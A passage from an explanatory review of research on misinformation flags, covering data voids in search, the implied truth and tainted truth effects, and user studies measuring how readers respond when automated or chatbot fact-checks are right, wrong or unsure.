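The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the fact-checkers often disagreed. Aslett and colleagues repeated the analysis for the first four experiments using only articles whose rating would stay the same if one fact-checker changed their mind. The effect on false articles was in the same direction but was no longer statistically significant in two of the four.

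### Why searches go wrong

The proposed explanation is the data void, a topic or phrase for which a search engine has little reliable material. False stories often contain phrases that reliable outlets never use, so searching for one of them finds the sites that repeat the story. The reader then sees several sources that seem to confirm the story.

In the fifth experiment, a browser plug-in recorded participants' Google results. Among people searching about false articles, 38% saw at least one link to an unreliable news site, compared with 15% of those searching about true articles. One false article warned of an "engineered famine" caused by COVID-19 lockdowns and vaccine mandates. Unreliable sources appeared in 63% of searches that included both "engineered" and "famine", but in none that included "famine" without "engineered".

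About 9% of all searches used just the article's headline or web address, and people with lower digital literacy were more likely to search this way. For false articles, 77% of these searches returned at least one unreliable source, compared with 21% of other searches. The difference remained when the researchers excluded the original article from the results.

Belief in false articles rose among people whose search results included a substantial share of unreliable sites, but not among those who saw only very reliable ones. This is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it, because participants chose their own search terms, and someone already inclined to believe in an engineered famine may be more likely to include the word "engineered" in a search.

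Reliable search results seem to have prevented the harm, but people who saw only very reliable sites were no less likely to believe the false article than people who hadn't searched. A reliable page about hunger in general may not address the claim that somebody engineered a famine.

Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues (2025, *Query Smarter, Trust Better*) looked more closely at the searches from the fifth experiment. Participants who correctly identified a false article made 1.82 searches on average, compared with 1.53 for those who believed it. Later searches tended to return better sources. People who reached the right answer used fewer words from the headline in their searches, and their wording moved further from it as they continued.

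The researchers then tried to use the design of the search page to teach people to search better, with limited success. Reading the full list of results seemed to help, probably because it gave people words that weren't in the article. As with the original data, differences between searchers may explain part of the pattern, because someone who is already suspicious of an article has more reason to search twice.

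Google has warned people about data voids with a banner saying that the search results may not include reliable information. Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, ran 1.4 million searches that people had shared on social media. The banner appeared on 0.021% of them in October 2023 and 0.015% in March 2024. By September 2024 the banner no longer appeared, although the results were hardly any better. Using their own model, the researchers identified 29 to 58 times as many low-quality data voids as Google had marked. If a flag prompts a reader to search and the search leads to a data void, the reader will therefore probably get no second warning.

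Not every study finds that searching backfires. *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* reports that 104 participants found misinformation videos less credible after an internet search, with their average rating falling from 2.2 to 1.9. They had rated the videos fairly low to begin with, which may help explain the difference. People may look for reasons to doubt a video they already distrust, but for more about a story they find plausible. If so, a flag could help by raising doubt before they search. Aslett and colleagues did not test this, because their participants searched without a flag on the article.

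### Asking a chatbot instead

Readers can ask a chatbot about a post without having to choose search terms. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that conversations with an AI made people less likely to believe false news but didn't give them a lasting ability to spot it. One participant thought a genuine news item about voting in Kyrgyzstan was probably fake, with a confidence of 60 out of 100. After the AI described the country's politics and mentioned reports from credible outlets, the participant rated the item real with a confidence of 100.

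The AI was right, so this counts as a successful check, but such a large change of mind after a short conversation would be worrying if the AI had been wrong. Grok's replies on X agreed with professional fact-checkers only slightly more than half the time. A reader who asks a chatbot about a flagged post may only be replacing one automated verdict with another.

AI summaries in search results raise the same difficulty. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) describes an audit of 7,491 summaries that Google placed with its search results. The researchers extracted 98,020 factual claims, about 13 per summary, and checked whether the cited sources supported each one. This test is valuable, but a summary can be faithful to its sources and still mislead if they come from a data void. A reader who wants to check a summary also has about 13 claims to verify instead of one.

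### What the flag would have to supply

The case for a low flagging threshold assumed that a reader who checks a post loses only a moment and ends up better informed. The search experiments partly support this for accurate posts. Searching raised belief in true articles from low-quality sources by 8 to 23 percentage points, so a check might well restore belief that a wrong flag had reduced. For false posts, however, they suggest that searching could cancel the benefit of a correct flag.

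If the post about dog bites calls the increase a "canine crime wave", a reader who sees a flag that reads only "Check this claim" is likely to search for that phrase. The results will probably come from others who use it. The flag could suggest neutral search terms, such as the city's name and "dog bite statistics". Better still, it could link to the city's figures, so that the reader can check the claim without searching.

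However, to add evidence to a flag, the platform has to find the right figures, which automated fact-checkers often fail to do, and the flag takes more work to produce. Suggesting search terms is easier, but people may ignore them, as many seem to have ignored the search advice that Elsweiler and colleagues tested. None of these experiments followed readers from a flag, through their own search, to a judgement about the post, so we can still only guess how much better a flag with evidence would work.

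## The kinds of error a flag can cause, and how to count them

A flag can change what readers believe about both the flagged post and unflagged posts. A platform that wants to know whether its flags help has to count four kinds of error.

| The reader's error | Example | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Disbelieving an accurate post that has a flag | Dog bites did double, but the post is labelled "False" | A false positive |
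| Believing a false post that has no flag, or that is marked accurate | Dog bites did not double, and the detector missed the post | A false negative |
| Believing unflagged posts more because others have flags | The reader assumes that someone has checked the dog-bite post | Flags on other posts |
| Distrusting accurate news in general | The reader doubts the city's own statistics | Repeated flags and warnings |

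Researchers have to compare each error with what readers would have believed without flags. Someone who believes a false post that the detector missed would probably have believed it anyway, so the platform has failed to help but has done no new harm. The platform does new harm if it marks the false post as accurate, or if the reader takes the missing flag as approval.

A correct flag can also lead readers to disbelieve an accurate post, as in the dog-bite example. In an experiment reported in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, correctly labelling headlines as AI-generated lowered their perceived accuracy by 0.12 points on a six-point scale. The drop was tiny, but people were sceptical even of true headlines.

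### Trusting posts without flags

When some posts carry flags, readers tend to find the unflagged ones more accurate as a result. This is called the implied truth effect. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated it in two experiments with Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks.

In the first study, 5,271 people rated the accuracy of 24 headlines, half of them false. One group saw no tags, and the other saw Facebook's old tag, "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", on six of the 12 false headlines. In the second study, 1,568 people said whether they would consider sharing each of 32 headlines. One group saw no tags, and another saw "FALSE" stamped in red on 12 of the 16 false headlines.

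| | No tags on any headline | Tagged headlines | Untagged headlines, when others had tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| False headlines, rated accuracy (0 to 1) | 0.220 | 0.187 | 0.229 |
| True headlines, rated accuracy (0 to 1) | 0.530 | – | 0.542 |
| False headlines, would consider sharing | 29.8% | 16.1% | 36.2% |
| True headlines, would consider sharing | 40.9% | – | 44.5% |

The tags worked on the headlines that had them, but they also made people slightly more likely to trust or share the untagged headlines. In the second experiment, 38.3% of the group that saw tags said they thought the untagged headlines had been checked and verified.

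That inference was reasonable, because 16 of the 20 untagged headlines were true, compared with half of all the headlines. People who trusted the untagged headlines more were therefore right on average, but they were wrong about the four that were false.

A third group in the second experiment also saw "TRUE" stamped on 12 of the 16 true headlines. This removed the effect. In this group, 26.9% would consider sharing an untagged false headline, slightly fewer than in the group without tags. But people also became less willing to share the true headlines that had no stamp, so a platform using this remedy would discourage people from sharing accurate posts it hadn't checked. It would also have to check far more posts.

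### How large the effect is

Pennycook and colleagues call both the warning effect and the implied truth effect in their first experiment "quite small". They worry about the implied truth effect because most false posts never get a flag, so a small increase in belief in many unflagged posts could outweigh a larger decrease in a few flagged ones. They estimate that tags do more harm than good if fact-checkers tag fewer than a third of false headlines.

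The calculation is simple. Let W be the fall in belief for a tagged false headline, I the rise for an untagged one, and t the share of false headlines with tags. The rise and the fall cancel out when tW = (1 − t)I, which gives:

t = I / (W + I)

With the accuracy ratings from the first experiment, W is 0.033 and I is 0.009, so the break-even share is about 21%. With the sharing figures from the second experiment, W is 13.7 points and I is 6.4, so the share is 32%. The estimate of a third therefore fits the sharing figures better than the accuracy ratings.

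It also assumes that I stays the same however few headlines are tagged, which is doubtful. Suppose a reader gives a headline a 50% chance of being true and knows that fact-checkers tag 75% of false headlines and no true ones. If the headline has no tag, the reader should raise that probability to 80%. If fact-checkers tag only 5% of false headlines, the reader should raise it only to about 51%. The researchers told participants in the second experiment that 75% of the headlines had been fact-checked, which no large platform could claim about its feed. They acknowledge that the effect may be smaller where people believe that most headlines go unchecked.

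Other evidence is mixed. *Real Solutions for Fake News*, which tested "Disputed" and "Rated false" tags, found no effect on belief in untagged headlines. But readers may overestimate how much a platform checks. In the first experiment, where the tag was easy to overlook, 21.5% of those asked still thought that untagged headlines had been verified.

Delays make the problem worse for false posts that eventually get a flag. Pennycook and colleagues cite a leaked 2017 email indicating that Facebook took more than three days to add its tag after fact-checkers had disputed a story. During that time, the story could seem more credible because other stories had tags and it didn't.

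Attention cues may have the same side effect. *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025) describes a browser tool that highlights possible fallacies in a text without judging whether its claims are true. One participant said the highlights might lead people to assume that the rest of the text was fine. That is only one person's remark, but readers could plausibly treat "Check this claim" as a sign that the posts around it need no checking.

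### Distrusting accurate news

Warnings can also make people reject accurate information, an error psychologists call the tainted truth effect. In an online experiment in April 2017, 434 Americans watched a four-minute video of speeches in Congress and then read a news article about them. The article was accurate, partly false or too vague to help. Half the participants then saw a warning that some of the information in the article was inaccurate. All participants took a multiple-choice test on 20 facts from the video.

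For people who had read the accurate article, the warning was wrong. It lowered their score by about 8 percentage points on one set of nine facts and by about 5 points on the other eleven, though the second drop was not statistically significant. They also chose "none of the answers are correct" for 15% of the questions instead of 7%. They still scored higher than people who had read the vague article, so they lost only part of what they had learned because of the false warning.

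Among people who had read the partly false article, the correct warning raised scores on the altered facts by only 6 points, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The harm from a wrong warning was therefore about as large as the benefit from a correct one. After a warning, people found the article less credible, but their opinion of the video did not change.

Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) looked for a wider effect in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*. In their study, 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong saw posts on a simulated social media site. Different groups saw a fact-check, tips for spotting misinformation or bias, or news coverage of misinformation, while a control group saw none of these. Everyone then rated several true and false claims.

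Almost all of the interventions reduced belief in both false and true claims in the United States and Poland. In Hong Kong the effects were mostly in the same direction but not statistically significant. General trust in institutions such as the media and science hardly changed.

This is good evidence that attempts to fight misinformation can make people doubt accurate claims, but none of the interventions was a flag on a post. The effects also seem to fade, since they had disappeared when the researchers surveyed the American participants again a week later. That is less reassuring for flags, because someone who uses social media every day might see new ones before the effect of the old ones wore off. (The researchers later declared funding from Facebook's parent company as a competing interest, in an *Author Correction* (2024).)

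### An experiment with wrong labels

None of these experiments compares the benefits of correct flags with the harm from wrong ones. Tafur and Sarkar (2023), in *User Perceptions of Automatic Fake News Detection*, measured both in the same people. They asked 40 participants from Mechanical Turk to judge whether 40 short news articles, half of them false, were fake or real.

Each participant judged 20 articles without help and 20 with a label giving the verdict of a fictitious detector. The researchers chose the labels so that 14 were right and six were wrong, three on false articles and three on accurate ones. Because all 20 articles in this half had labels, many of which said "real", readers never had to interpret a missing flag.

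| Share of articles judged correctly | False articles | Accurate articles | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | 63.0% | 58.0% | 60.5% |
| With labels | 75.3% | 60.8% | 68.0% |
| Correct labels only | 85.7% | 72.1% | 78.9% |
| Wrong labels only | 50.8% | 34.2% | 42.5% |

The labels helped overall, even though the detector was wrong 30% of the time. Nearly all of the improvement was on false articles. On accurate ones, the gain from correct labels barely exceeded the loss from wrong ones. When an accurate article was labelled fake, only about a third of judgements were correct.

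These figures also show how accurate a detector has to be before its labels help. If it is right for a share a of the articles, readers should judge 78.9% of those correctly and 42.5% of the rest. Labels stop helping when the total equals the 60.5% that readers manage alone:

78.9a + 42.5(1 − a) = 60.5

This gives a break-even accuracy of about 49% overall, 35% for false articles and 63% for accurate ones. The last figure matters most because most posts in a real feed are accurate. If 5% of the articles were false, the overall break-even accuracy would be about 62%, not far below the accuracy of the detector in the experiment.

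The calculation assumes that readers would respond to each label the same way however accurate the detector was. They probably wouldn't if they could see that it was often wrong, but nobody told these participants the right answers. The numbers are also imprecise, because only 12 of the 40 articles ever had a wrong label and the 34.2% comes from 120 judgements of six articles.

### Is no label better than a wrong one?

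Tafur and Sarkar conclude that no warning is better than an incorrect one. This is right for a single article, since readers judged 60.5% of articles correctly without a label and 42.5% with a wrong one. But a platform doesn't know which of its labels are wrong, so it can't remove only those. Without any labels, the average participant would have judged about one and a half fewer articles correctly out of 20.

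A platform can withhold the labels that are most likely to be wrong. A "fake" label raised the share of correct judgements by 22.7 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 23.8 when it was wrong. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the label is worth showing only if it is right at least 51% of the time, which is close to the 50% threshold derived earlier for readers who believe every flag.

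The flags from the detector in the earlier example were right 30% of the time, well below the break-even figures. If readers responded to them as these participants did, each flag would lower the chance of a correct judgement by about 10 percentage points on average, even though the detector's overall accuracy of 89.5% is far above those figures.

### Believing less or judging better

*Evaluation Metrics for Misinformation Warning Interventions* (Zubairu, Abdou and Matrawy, 2025) reports that one of the most common measures of whether a warning works is how accurate people think a post is after seeing the warning. But there is no standard set of measures, and whether a flag seems to succeed can depend on which ones a study uses.

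Suppose a warning reduces the share of false posts that readers believe from 40% to 30%, and the share of accurate posts they believe from 80% to 70%. In a feed of 1,000 posts, 50 of them false, readers would believe five fewer false posts and 95 fewer accurate ones. A researcher who measured only belief in false posts would miss the second effect and call the warning a success.

Measuring discernment avoids this mistake. The simplest measure is belief in accurate posts minus belief in false ones. In the invented example, it is 40 points both before and after the warning, so readers have become more suspicious without getting better at telling the posts apart. Hoes and colleagues calculated this measure only after a reviewer asked for it.

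In the first experiment by Pennycook and colleagues, the implied truth effect raised belief in untagged true headlines as well as false ones, so it barely changed discernment. The gap in belief between true and false untagged headlines was 0.313, compared with 0.310 in the group without tags. In the second experiment, which measured sharing, the gap narrowed from 11.1 points to 8.3. The effect may therefore harm what people share more than how well they judge, although the two experiments also differed in other ways.

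Signal detection theory uses separate measures for how well readers distinguish false articles from accurate ones and how readily they call an article false. It assumes that each article arouses some degree of suspicion, and that a reader says "fake" when the suspicion passes a cut-off. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the average suspicion aroused by false articles and by accurate ones, measured in standard deviations. The criterion (c) is the position of the cut-off. It is zero if the cut-off is halfway between the two averages, and negative if the cut-off is lower, so that the reader says "fake" more readily.

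Let H be the share of false articles that readers call fake, and F the share of accurate articles that they call fake. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The table applies these formulas to Tafur and Sarkar's results.

| | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | 63.0% | 42.0% | 0.53 | −0.065 |
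| With labels | 75.3% | 39.2% | 0.96 | −0.205 |
| Articles labelled "fake" | 85.7% | 65.8% | 0.66 | −0.74 |
| Articles labelled "real" | 50.8% | 27.9% | 0.61 | +0.28 |

With labels, readers were better at telling false articles from accurate ones, but they were also more inclined to call articles fake. The values are approximate because they come from averages across participants rather than separate calculations for each person.

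The two bottom rows show that, among articles with the same label, readers were hardly better at telling false from accurate than they were without labels. Their cut-off changed with the label, so they called articles fake much more readily when the label was "fake" than when it was "real". The higher overall d′ therefore came mostly from information in the labels.

If the labels had prompted people to examine the articles more closely, d′ should have risen clearly within each group too. However, the experiment had so few mislabelled articles that it could have missed a modest rise. Its labels also gave a verdict, worded as what "our system believes". Readers might respond differently to a label that pointed to something they could check.

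### Measuring over-reliance

Accuracy cannot show whether readers are using their own judgement. Four of Tafur and Sarkar's participants gave up judging altogether and followed the label every time. Since 70% of the labels were right, these four must have been right about 70% of the labelled articles, slightly better than the average of 68.0%.

How often readers agree with the labels isn't a much better measure. On average, participants agreed with 72.5% of them. A perfect judge who ignored the labels would have agreed with 70%, because 70% were right. A rate of 72.5% could therefore come from an excellent judge or from someone who follows most labels without thinking.

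Over-reliance shows up only when the label is wrong. Participants agreed with 57.8% of the wrong labels, but this overstates the labels' influence, because participants also misjudged 39.5% of the articles that had no label. The wrong labels therefore added about 18 percentage points to the error rate, turning roughly three in ten judgements that would otherwise have been right into errors.

The same correction shows that labels had about the same influence whether they were right or wrong. Tafur and Sarkar point out that participants agreed with correct labels 78.9% of the time and with wrong ones 57.8% of the time. But without labels, participants already gave the right answer 60.5% of the time and the wrong answer 39.5% of the time, so both kinds of label raised agreement by about 18 points. The gap in agreement is therefore not evidence that people could tell which labels to trust.

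A better experiment would ask people to judge each post before and after seeing the flag. Researchers could then count how many people abandoned a right answer because of a wrong flag, and how many kept a wrong answer despite a correct flag. But people who have already committed to an answer may treat the flag differently from people scrolling through a feed.

Researchers have to include enough wrong flags on purpose. If a detector is right 95% of the time, someone who sees 20 of its labels will see only one wrong label on average, which is too few to show much about how that person handles errors. For attention cues, researchers could also measure what Zubairu and colleagues call the alternative visit rate, which is how often people go to another source after a warning. Combined with deliberately wrong flags, this measure could show whether the people who go to another source are also the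 ones who catch the mistake.

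## User studies in which the flags were sometimes wrong

Tafur and Sarkar's participants judged articles better with labels that were wrong 30% of the time than with no labels. The study had only 40 participants and a few wrong labels, and larger experiments have been less encouraging.

### A chatbot that was often unsure

In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) tested fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, an early version of OpenAI's chatbot. They showed 2,159 Americans the same 40 headlines about US politics, half of them false. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it.

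Each set of participants was divided into four groups of roughly 240 to 310 people. One group saw only the headlines, and another also saw ChatGPT's answer under each headline. A third could click a button to reveal the answer, and a fourth saw fact-checks written by people.

The model is long out of date, but its mixture of right, wrong and inconclusive answers makes the experiment useful:

| | Answered "true" | Unsure | Answered "false" |
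|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true headlines | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| 20 false headlines | 0 | 2 | 18 |

ChatGPT identified 90% of the false headlines, and 18 of the 22 headlines it called false were false. But its answers did not help people tell true headlines from false ones. Discernment in belief was 4.5 percentage points lower among people who always saw the answers than among those who saw none. The 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 10.0 points to a rise of 0.9, so the answers may have done no harm, but a large benefit is very unlikely. Discernment in sharing hardly changed.

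DeVerna and colleagues then analysed each kind of answer separately, which they had not originally planned to do. People were 12.8 points less likely to believe the four true headlines that ChatGPT labelled false, and 9.1 points more likely to believe the two false headlines for which its answer was uncertain. The answers had one good effect, making people 11.1 points more willing to share the three true headlines that ChatGPT correctly labelled true.

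The two harmful effects on belief account for 3.5 of the 4.5 points by which discernment fell. The wrong answers lowered average belief across all 20 true headlines by about 2.6 points, and the unsure answers raised average belief in the false headlines by about 0.9 points.

But ChatGPT also gave 18 correct warnings, which seem to have had almost no effect. If they had worked as well as the correct labels in Tafur and Sarkar's experiment, they would have raised discernment by about 20 points and easily outweighed the errors. Fact-checks written by people hardly reduced belief in the false headlines either, so the reason may be the headlines or the participants rather than ChatGPT.

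It is also unclear why unsure answers made false headlines more believable. ChatGPT typically said that something was "possible" but that it had no information about it, which readers could take as mild support. Or readers may have noticed that ChatGPT called many headlines false and assumed it would have said so again if the headline were false. That would resemble the implied truth effect. However, the researchers report no similar rise for the 13 true headlines with unsure answers, and the effect was found on only two headlines, so it may depend on something peculiar to them.

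### Readers who chose to see the answer

The button is the closest thing in this experiment to a prompt to check, since readers decided whether to look. Participants judging belief opened an average of 21.6 of the 40 answers. Across the belief and sharing groups, about half the participants opened nearly all the answers and the rest opened only a few.

People who opened ChatGPT's answer were 29 points more likely than people who left it closed to believe a false headline that ChatGPT had correctly called false. They were also 17 points less likely to believe a true headline that it had wrongly called false.

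These figures don't show how the answers affected people, because participants chose which answers to open. Someone who already believes a headline may open the answer hoping for confirmation, and then ignore it. People who open everything may also be more trusting in general. DeVerna and colleagues acknowledge this self-selection.

Comparing the whole groups is a better test, because the researchers assigned people to the group with the button at random. If opening an answer had caused the differences, discernment in the button group should have been about 15 points lower than in the group without answers, given how many answers people opened. It was only 0.3 points lower, with a confidence interval from 5.5 points lower to 5.0 points higher. Most of the apparent harm must therefore come from differences in who opened which answers.

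A platform could use its own data and overestimate how much a flag improves readers' judgement. If people who tap "Check this claim" are better judges than people who don't, the reason may be that careful readers are more likely to tap it.

### Why the human fact-checks did better

Fact-checks written by people raised discernment by 18.1 points for belief and 9.0 points for sharing. The two kinds of fact-check differed in more than authorship, so it doesn't follow that readers need human fact-checkers.

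All the human fact-checks were correct and began with a definite verdict, whereas ChatGPT gave a correct verdict on only 21 of the 40 headlines. The human fact-checks also covered the publisher's reputation. The researchers told participants when an answer came from ChatGPT, but didn't say who had written the human fact-checks. They added the human group a year later, at reviewers' request, when people had had more time to learn whether the stories were true.

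The experiment therefore shows that correct, definite fact-checks can help readers. A chatbot that gave the same 40 verdicts might have helped them just as much.

Most of the benefit came from the true headlines. Belief in them rose by 15.6 points, while belief in false ones fell by only about 2.4. This matters for flags because a platform that marks only suspicious posts never tells readers that a post is true.

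### A newer chatbot that was usually right

In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) ran two studies, with 412 and 293 Americans, using a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with web search. Participants rated their trust in eight political headlines, half of them false, from 1 to 5. They then asked the chatbot about each headline at least once and rated their trust in the headline again. The chatbot had to begin its answers with "True", "False" or "Unverifiable" and cite sources.

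There were two versions of the chatbot, one drawing on left-leaning news outlets and the other on right-leaning ones. They were right about 80% to 91% of the headlines, depending on the version, the study and whether the headlines were true. In the first study everyone used both versions, and in the second people chose one. The table shows the average change in trust:

| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | First study | Second study |
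|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

Correct verdicts clearly helped in this study, unlike most of ChatGPT's correct answers in the older experiment. But a wrong "False" reduced trust in a true headline about as much as a correct "True" increased it, and slightly more than a correct "False" reduced trust in a false headline.

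People resisted wrong verdicts somewhat better when the headline was false. A wrong "True" verdict raised trust by only 0.45 in the first study and 0.27 in the second. Perhaps some participants already had good reasons to doubt those headlines, and the chatbot's sources did not remove those doubts.

He and colleagues had no group that rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, so some of the changes could have come from rating them a second time. That can't easily explain why trust in true headlines rose by about a point after one verdict and fell by about a point after the other. The chatbot's errors also arose naturally and weren't randomly assigned to headlines. It probably made more mistakes on headlines for which the available evidence was confusing, and participants saw that evidence along with the verdict.

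Political suspicion of the chatbot had little effect on how people responded overall, so it did little to protect them from wrong verdicts. In the first study, people's trust in true headlines far from their own politics rose less when the chatbot also seemed politically distant, but false headlines showed no such pattern.

In both studies, the label "Unverifiable" reduced trust in false headlines, the reverse of what DeVerna and colleagues found for unsure answers. The one-word label may sound like a warning, whereas a sentence that begins by calling the claim possible may sound encouraging. The different models, dates and participants could also explain the discrepancy.

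*CANDY* (2025) tested assistance from language models on Chinese misinformation. The assistance raised people's accuracy at every level of education, and they did best with both a model and web search. Overall accuracy can rise even if people follow many of a model's wrong answers, so this result doesn't rule out harm from those answers.

*The Power of the Crowd* reports that mistaken corrections by other social media users can also make true news seem less accurate. Replacing software with volunteers would therefore reduce this problem only if the volunteers made fewer mistakes.

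### Do a few errors cancel the benefit?

Hartwig and colleagues tested this more directly by comparing correct and faulty versions of the same interventions. They divided 1,004 Americans into 30 groups of about 33. Each person saw 18 posts, half of them false, in an imitation of X, TikTok or Telegram. Three control groups, one for each platform, saw no intervention.

The other groups saw one of five interventions:

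- a professional fact-check
- a community note
- "indicators", which said that a post was probably false and listed clues such as dramatic music
- an accuracy prompt, which asked people to rate a post's accuracy
- a video shown beforehand about manipulation techniques, which psychologists call inoculation

All five interventions had a flawless version, and all except the video also had a faulty one. In the faulty version, three of the nine false posts had no intervention and two of the nine accurate posts had one by mistake, an error rate of 28%. With the indicators, the three missed posts instead carried a message saying that they were probably accurate.

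The flawless fact-checks and indicators significantly reduced how accurate people thought the misinformation was, and community notes had a weaker effect. None of the faulty versions had a significant effect. No intervention, flawless or faulty, significantly reduced people's intention to share misinformation.

In an interview with ATHENE, a German cybersecurity research centre, Katrin Hartwig said that once the interventions made errors, "their positive effect disappeared completely" (ATHENE's *New study* (2026)). This claim is stronger than the results justify, because a non-significant result means that the researchers couldn't rule out an effect of zero. A moderate benefit may still have remained.

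Some loss was also inevitable, because a fact-check cannot directly reduce belief in a post it isn't attached to. Only six of the nine false posts had a fact-check in the faulty versions, so the average effect over all nine would fall by a third even if each fact-check worked as well as before.

That could easily turn a significant result into a non-significant one. Suppose a flag lowers the rated accuracy of a false post by 0.4 standard deviations, a measure of how much people's average ratings vary. Researchers compare 100 people who see flags with 100 who don't, roughly the number Hartwig and colleagues had for each intervention across the three platforms. They have about an 81% chance of finding a significant effect. If a third of the false posts then lose their flags and the remaining flags work as well as before, the average effect drops to about 0.27 standard deviations and the chance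 drops to 47%, so the researchers would find no significant effect more often than not.

The actual analysis used a more elaborate statistical model, so these percentages don't apply to it directly. The example only shows that the researchers could have obtained their result without any loss of trust in the flags.

Readers may also have lost trust in the flags. They found the faulty interventions less helpful and more annoying than the flawless ones, even though they weren't told which posts were true until the end, so some of them probably noticed mistakes. Comparing only the six false posts that were flagged in both versions could show whether lost trust or the missing flags explain the result. If the flags worked equally well on those posts in both versions, the missing flags would explain it, but if they worked less well in the faulty version, readers had probably started to discount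 them.

The accuracy prompts were the only attention cue in the experiment. Hartwig and colleagues do not report that the prompts improved accuracy ratings, even in the flawless version. However, all participants had to rate the accuracy of every post, so even the control groups were getting something very like the prompt. This would have hidden much of its benefit.

### When people follow a detector's advice

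An average effect doesn't show which advice people followed. Snijders and colleagues (2022), in *Humans and Algorithms Detecting Fake News*, recorded people's answers before and after advice from a fake-news detector, as well as their confidence. The 110 participants, mostly Dutch students, each judged up to 15 American news articles from a set in which slightly under half were fake. After answering, they could ask for the detector's verdict and then change their answer. They learned whether each article was fake before moving on to the next.

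The detector was right 67% of the time. Participants asked for its advice on 81% of the articles, but their accuracy rose only from 64% to 66%, which was not statistically significant.

| What happened | Judgements | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Participant did not ask for advice | 302 | 71% |
| Advice agreed, and participant kept the answer | 665 | 79% |
| Advice agreed, but participant changed the answer | 25 | 48% |
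| Advice disagreed, and participant followed it | 265 | 57% |
| Advice disagreed, and participant kept the answer | 353 | 47% |

Each article was either real or fake, so when a participant and the detector disagreed, exactly one of them was right. Of the 265 answers that participants changed to match the detector, about 151 went from wrong to right and about 114 from right to wrong, so the advice caused about three mistakes for every four it corrected.

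The same figures show that participants could hardly tell correct advice from incorrect. They followed about 45% of the correct advice that contradicted them and 41% of the incorrect advice. Following the detector every time they asked for its advice would have raised their overall accuracy to only about 68%. To do much better, they would have needed to recognise its mistakes.

Participants tended to trust their own judgement when they felt sure about a particular article. When someone was one point more confident about an article than usual, on a five-point scale, the odds that they would follow advice that contradicted them fell by more than half. But people who were generally confident followed such advice about as often as people who were generally unsure.

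Readers' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. One extra point of confidence raised the odds of a correct final answer by only about 15%. A reader who checks flagged posts only when unsure will therefore skip many of the posts they have misjudged.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness across ten sets of decisions, which ranged from medical diagnoses to headlines and included data from DeVerna and colleagues' experiment. When an AI system disagreed with people, they adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. They distinguished good advice from bad somewhat better than the Dutch students did, but still rejected most of the advice that would have corrected them.

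Both results suggest that readers often ignore what the software tells them, but at the wrong times.

### Why the results differ

The four main experiments differed in several ways that could change the result:

| Experiment | Where the checks appeared | Wrong or inconclusive checks | Did people learn the truth as they went? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snijders and colleagues | On any article, on request | 33% wrong | Yes | Accuracy rose by 2 points (not significant) |
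| DeVerna and colleagues, answers always shown | On every headline | 10% wrong, 38% unsure | No | Discernment fell by 4.5 points (not significant) |
| Hartwig and colleagues, faulty versions | Mainly on suspected posts | 28% wrong, including missing checks | No | No significant change in belief in false posts |
| He and colleagues | On every headline | 9% to 20% wrong or inconclusive | No | Trust followed the verdict, whether right or wrong |

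The study by He and colleagues used the most accurate system and found the clearest benefit, but error rate alone can't explain the differences between the studies. Tafur and Sarkar found a sizeable benefit with labels that were wrong 30% of the time, while Snijders and colleagues found almost none with an error rate of 33%. A detector adds little if readers are already nearly as accurate as it is and can't tell when it is wrong. The Dutch students in Snijders and colleagues' study were right 64% of the time before they saw any advice, compared with 60.5% for Tafur and Sarkar's participants without labels.

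Whether every headline gets a verdict also matters. Suppose a feed has 1,000 headlines, 50 of them false, and a chatbot is right about 90% of each kind. It labels 45 false headlines and 95 true ones "False". If readers respond as they did in the first study by He and colleagues, trust falls by a total of about 35 points for those false headlines and 91 points for those true ones. A platform that showed only the "False" verdicts would do more than twice as much harm as good, if a point of trust matters equally in both cases.

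If the platform also showed "True" on the other 855 true headlines, the total gain in trust would be about 795 points, far more than the harm. Readers would surely respond less strongly to a label that appeared on most posts. Still, an experiment that labels every headline may make a system that flags only suspect headlines look better than it is.

All these experiments also used sets of posts in which about half were false. In Hartwig and colleagues' faulty versions, six of the eight posts that received an intervention were false, a precision of 75%. At the same error rates, precision would be about 14% in a feed where 5% of posts were false. Hartwig and colleagues say their error rate is higher than that of promising recent detectors. That may be true, but a reader of a real feed could still see a much larger share of wrong flags than their participants did.

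The kind of error matters too. Snijders and colleagues, like Tafur and Sarkar, set their detector's accuracy in advance, but real systems make mistakes for reasons that may also mislead readers. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested answers to factual questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had got right. When the answers came without sources or explanations, participants agreed with 78% of the wrong ones and 67% of the correct ones. The researchers attribute this to their choice of hard questions, so it is not a general rule. But posts that are hard for a detector may often be hard for readers too, which would leave readers least able to correct the detector on the posts it is most likely to get wrong.

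Finally, researchers choose posts that they can establish as true or false. On a live platform, an experimenter would struggle to say which flags were wrong, because even professional fact-checkers often disagree. *Fact-check?* cites a comparison of 188 posts in which fact-checkers agreed only 59.3% of the time.

### Telling readers about the errors

In a study by Snijders and colleagues, participants became less willing to ask for the detector's advice and to follow it as the detector made more mistakes. They could adjust because they learned after each article whether it was true, which readers of a feed seldom find out.

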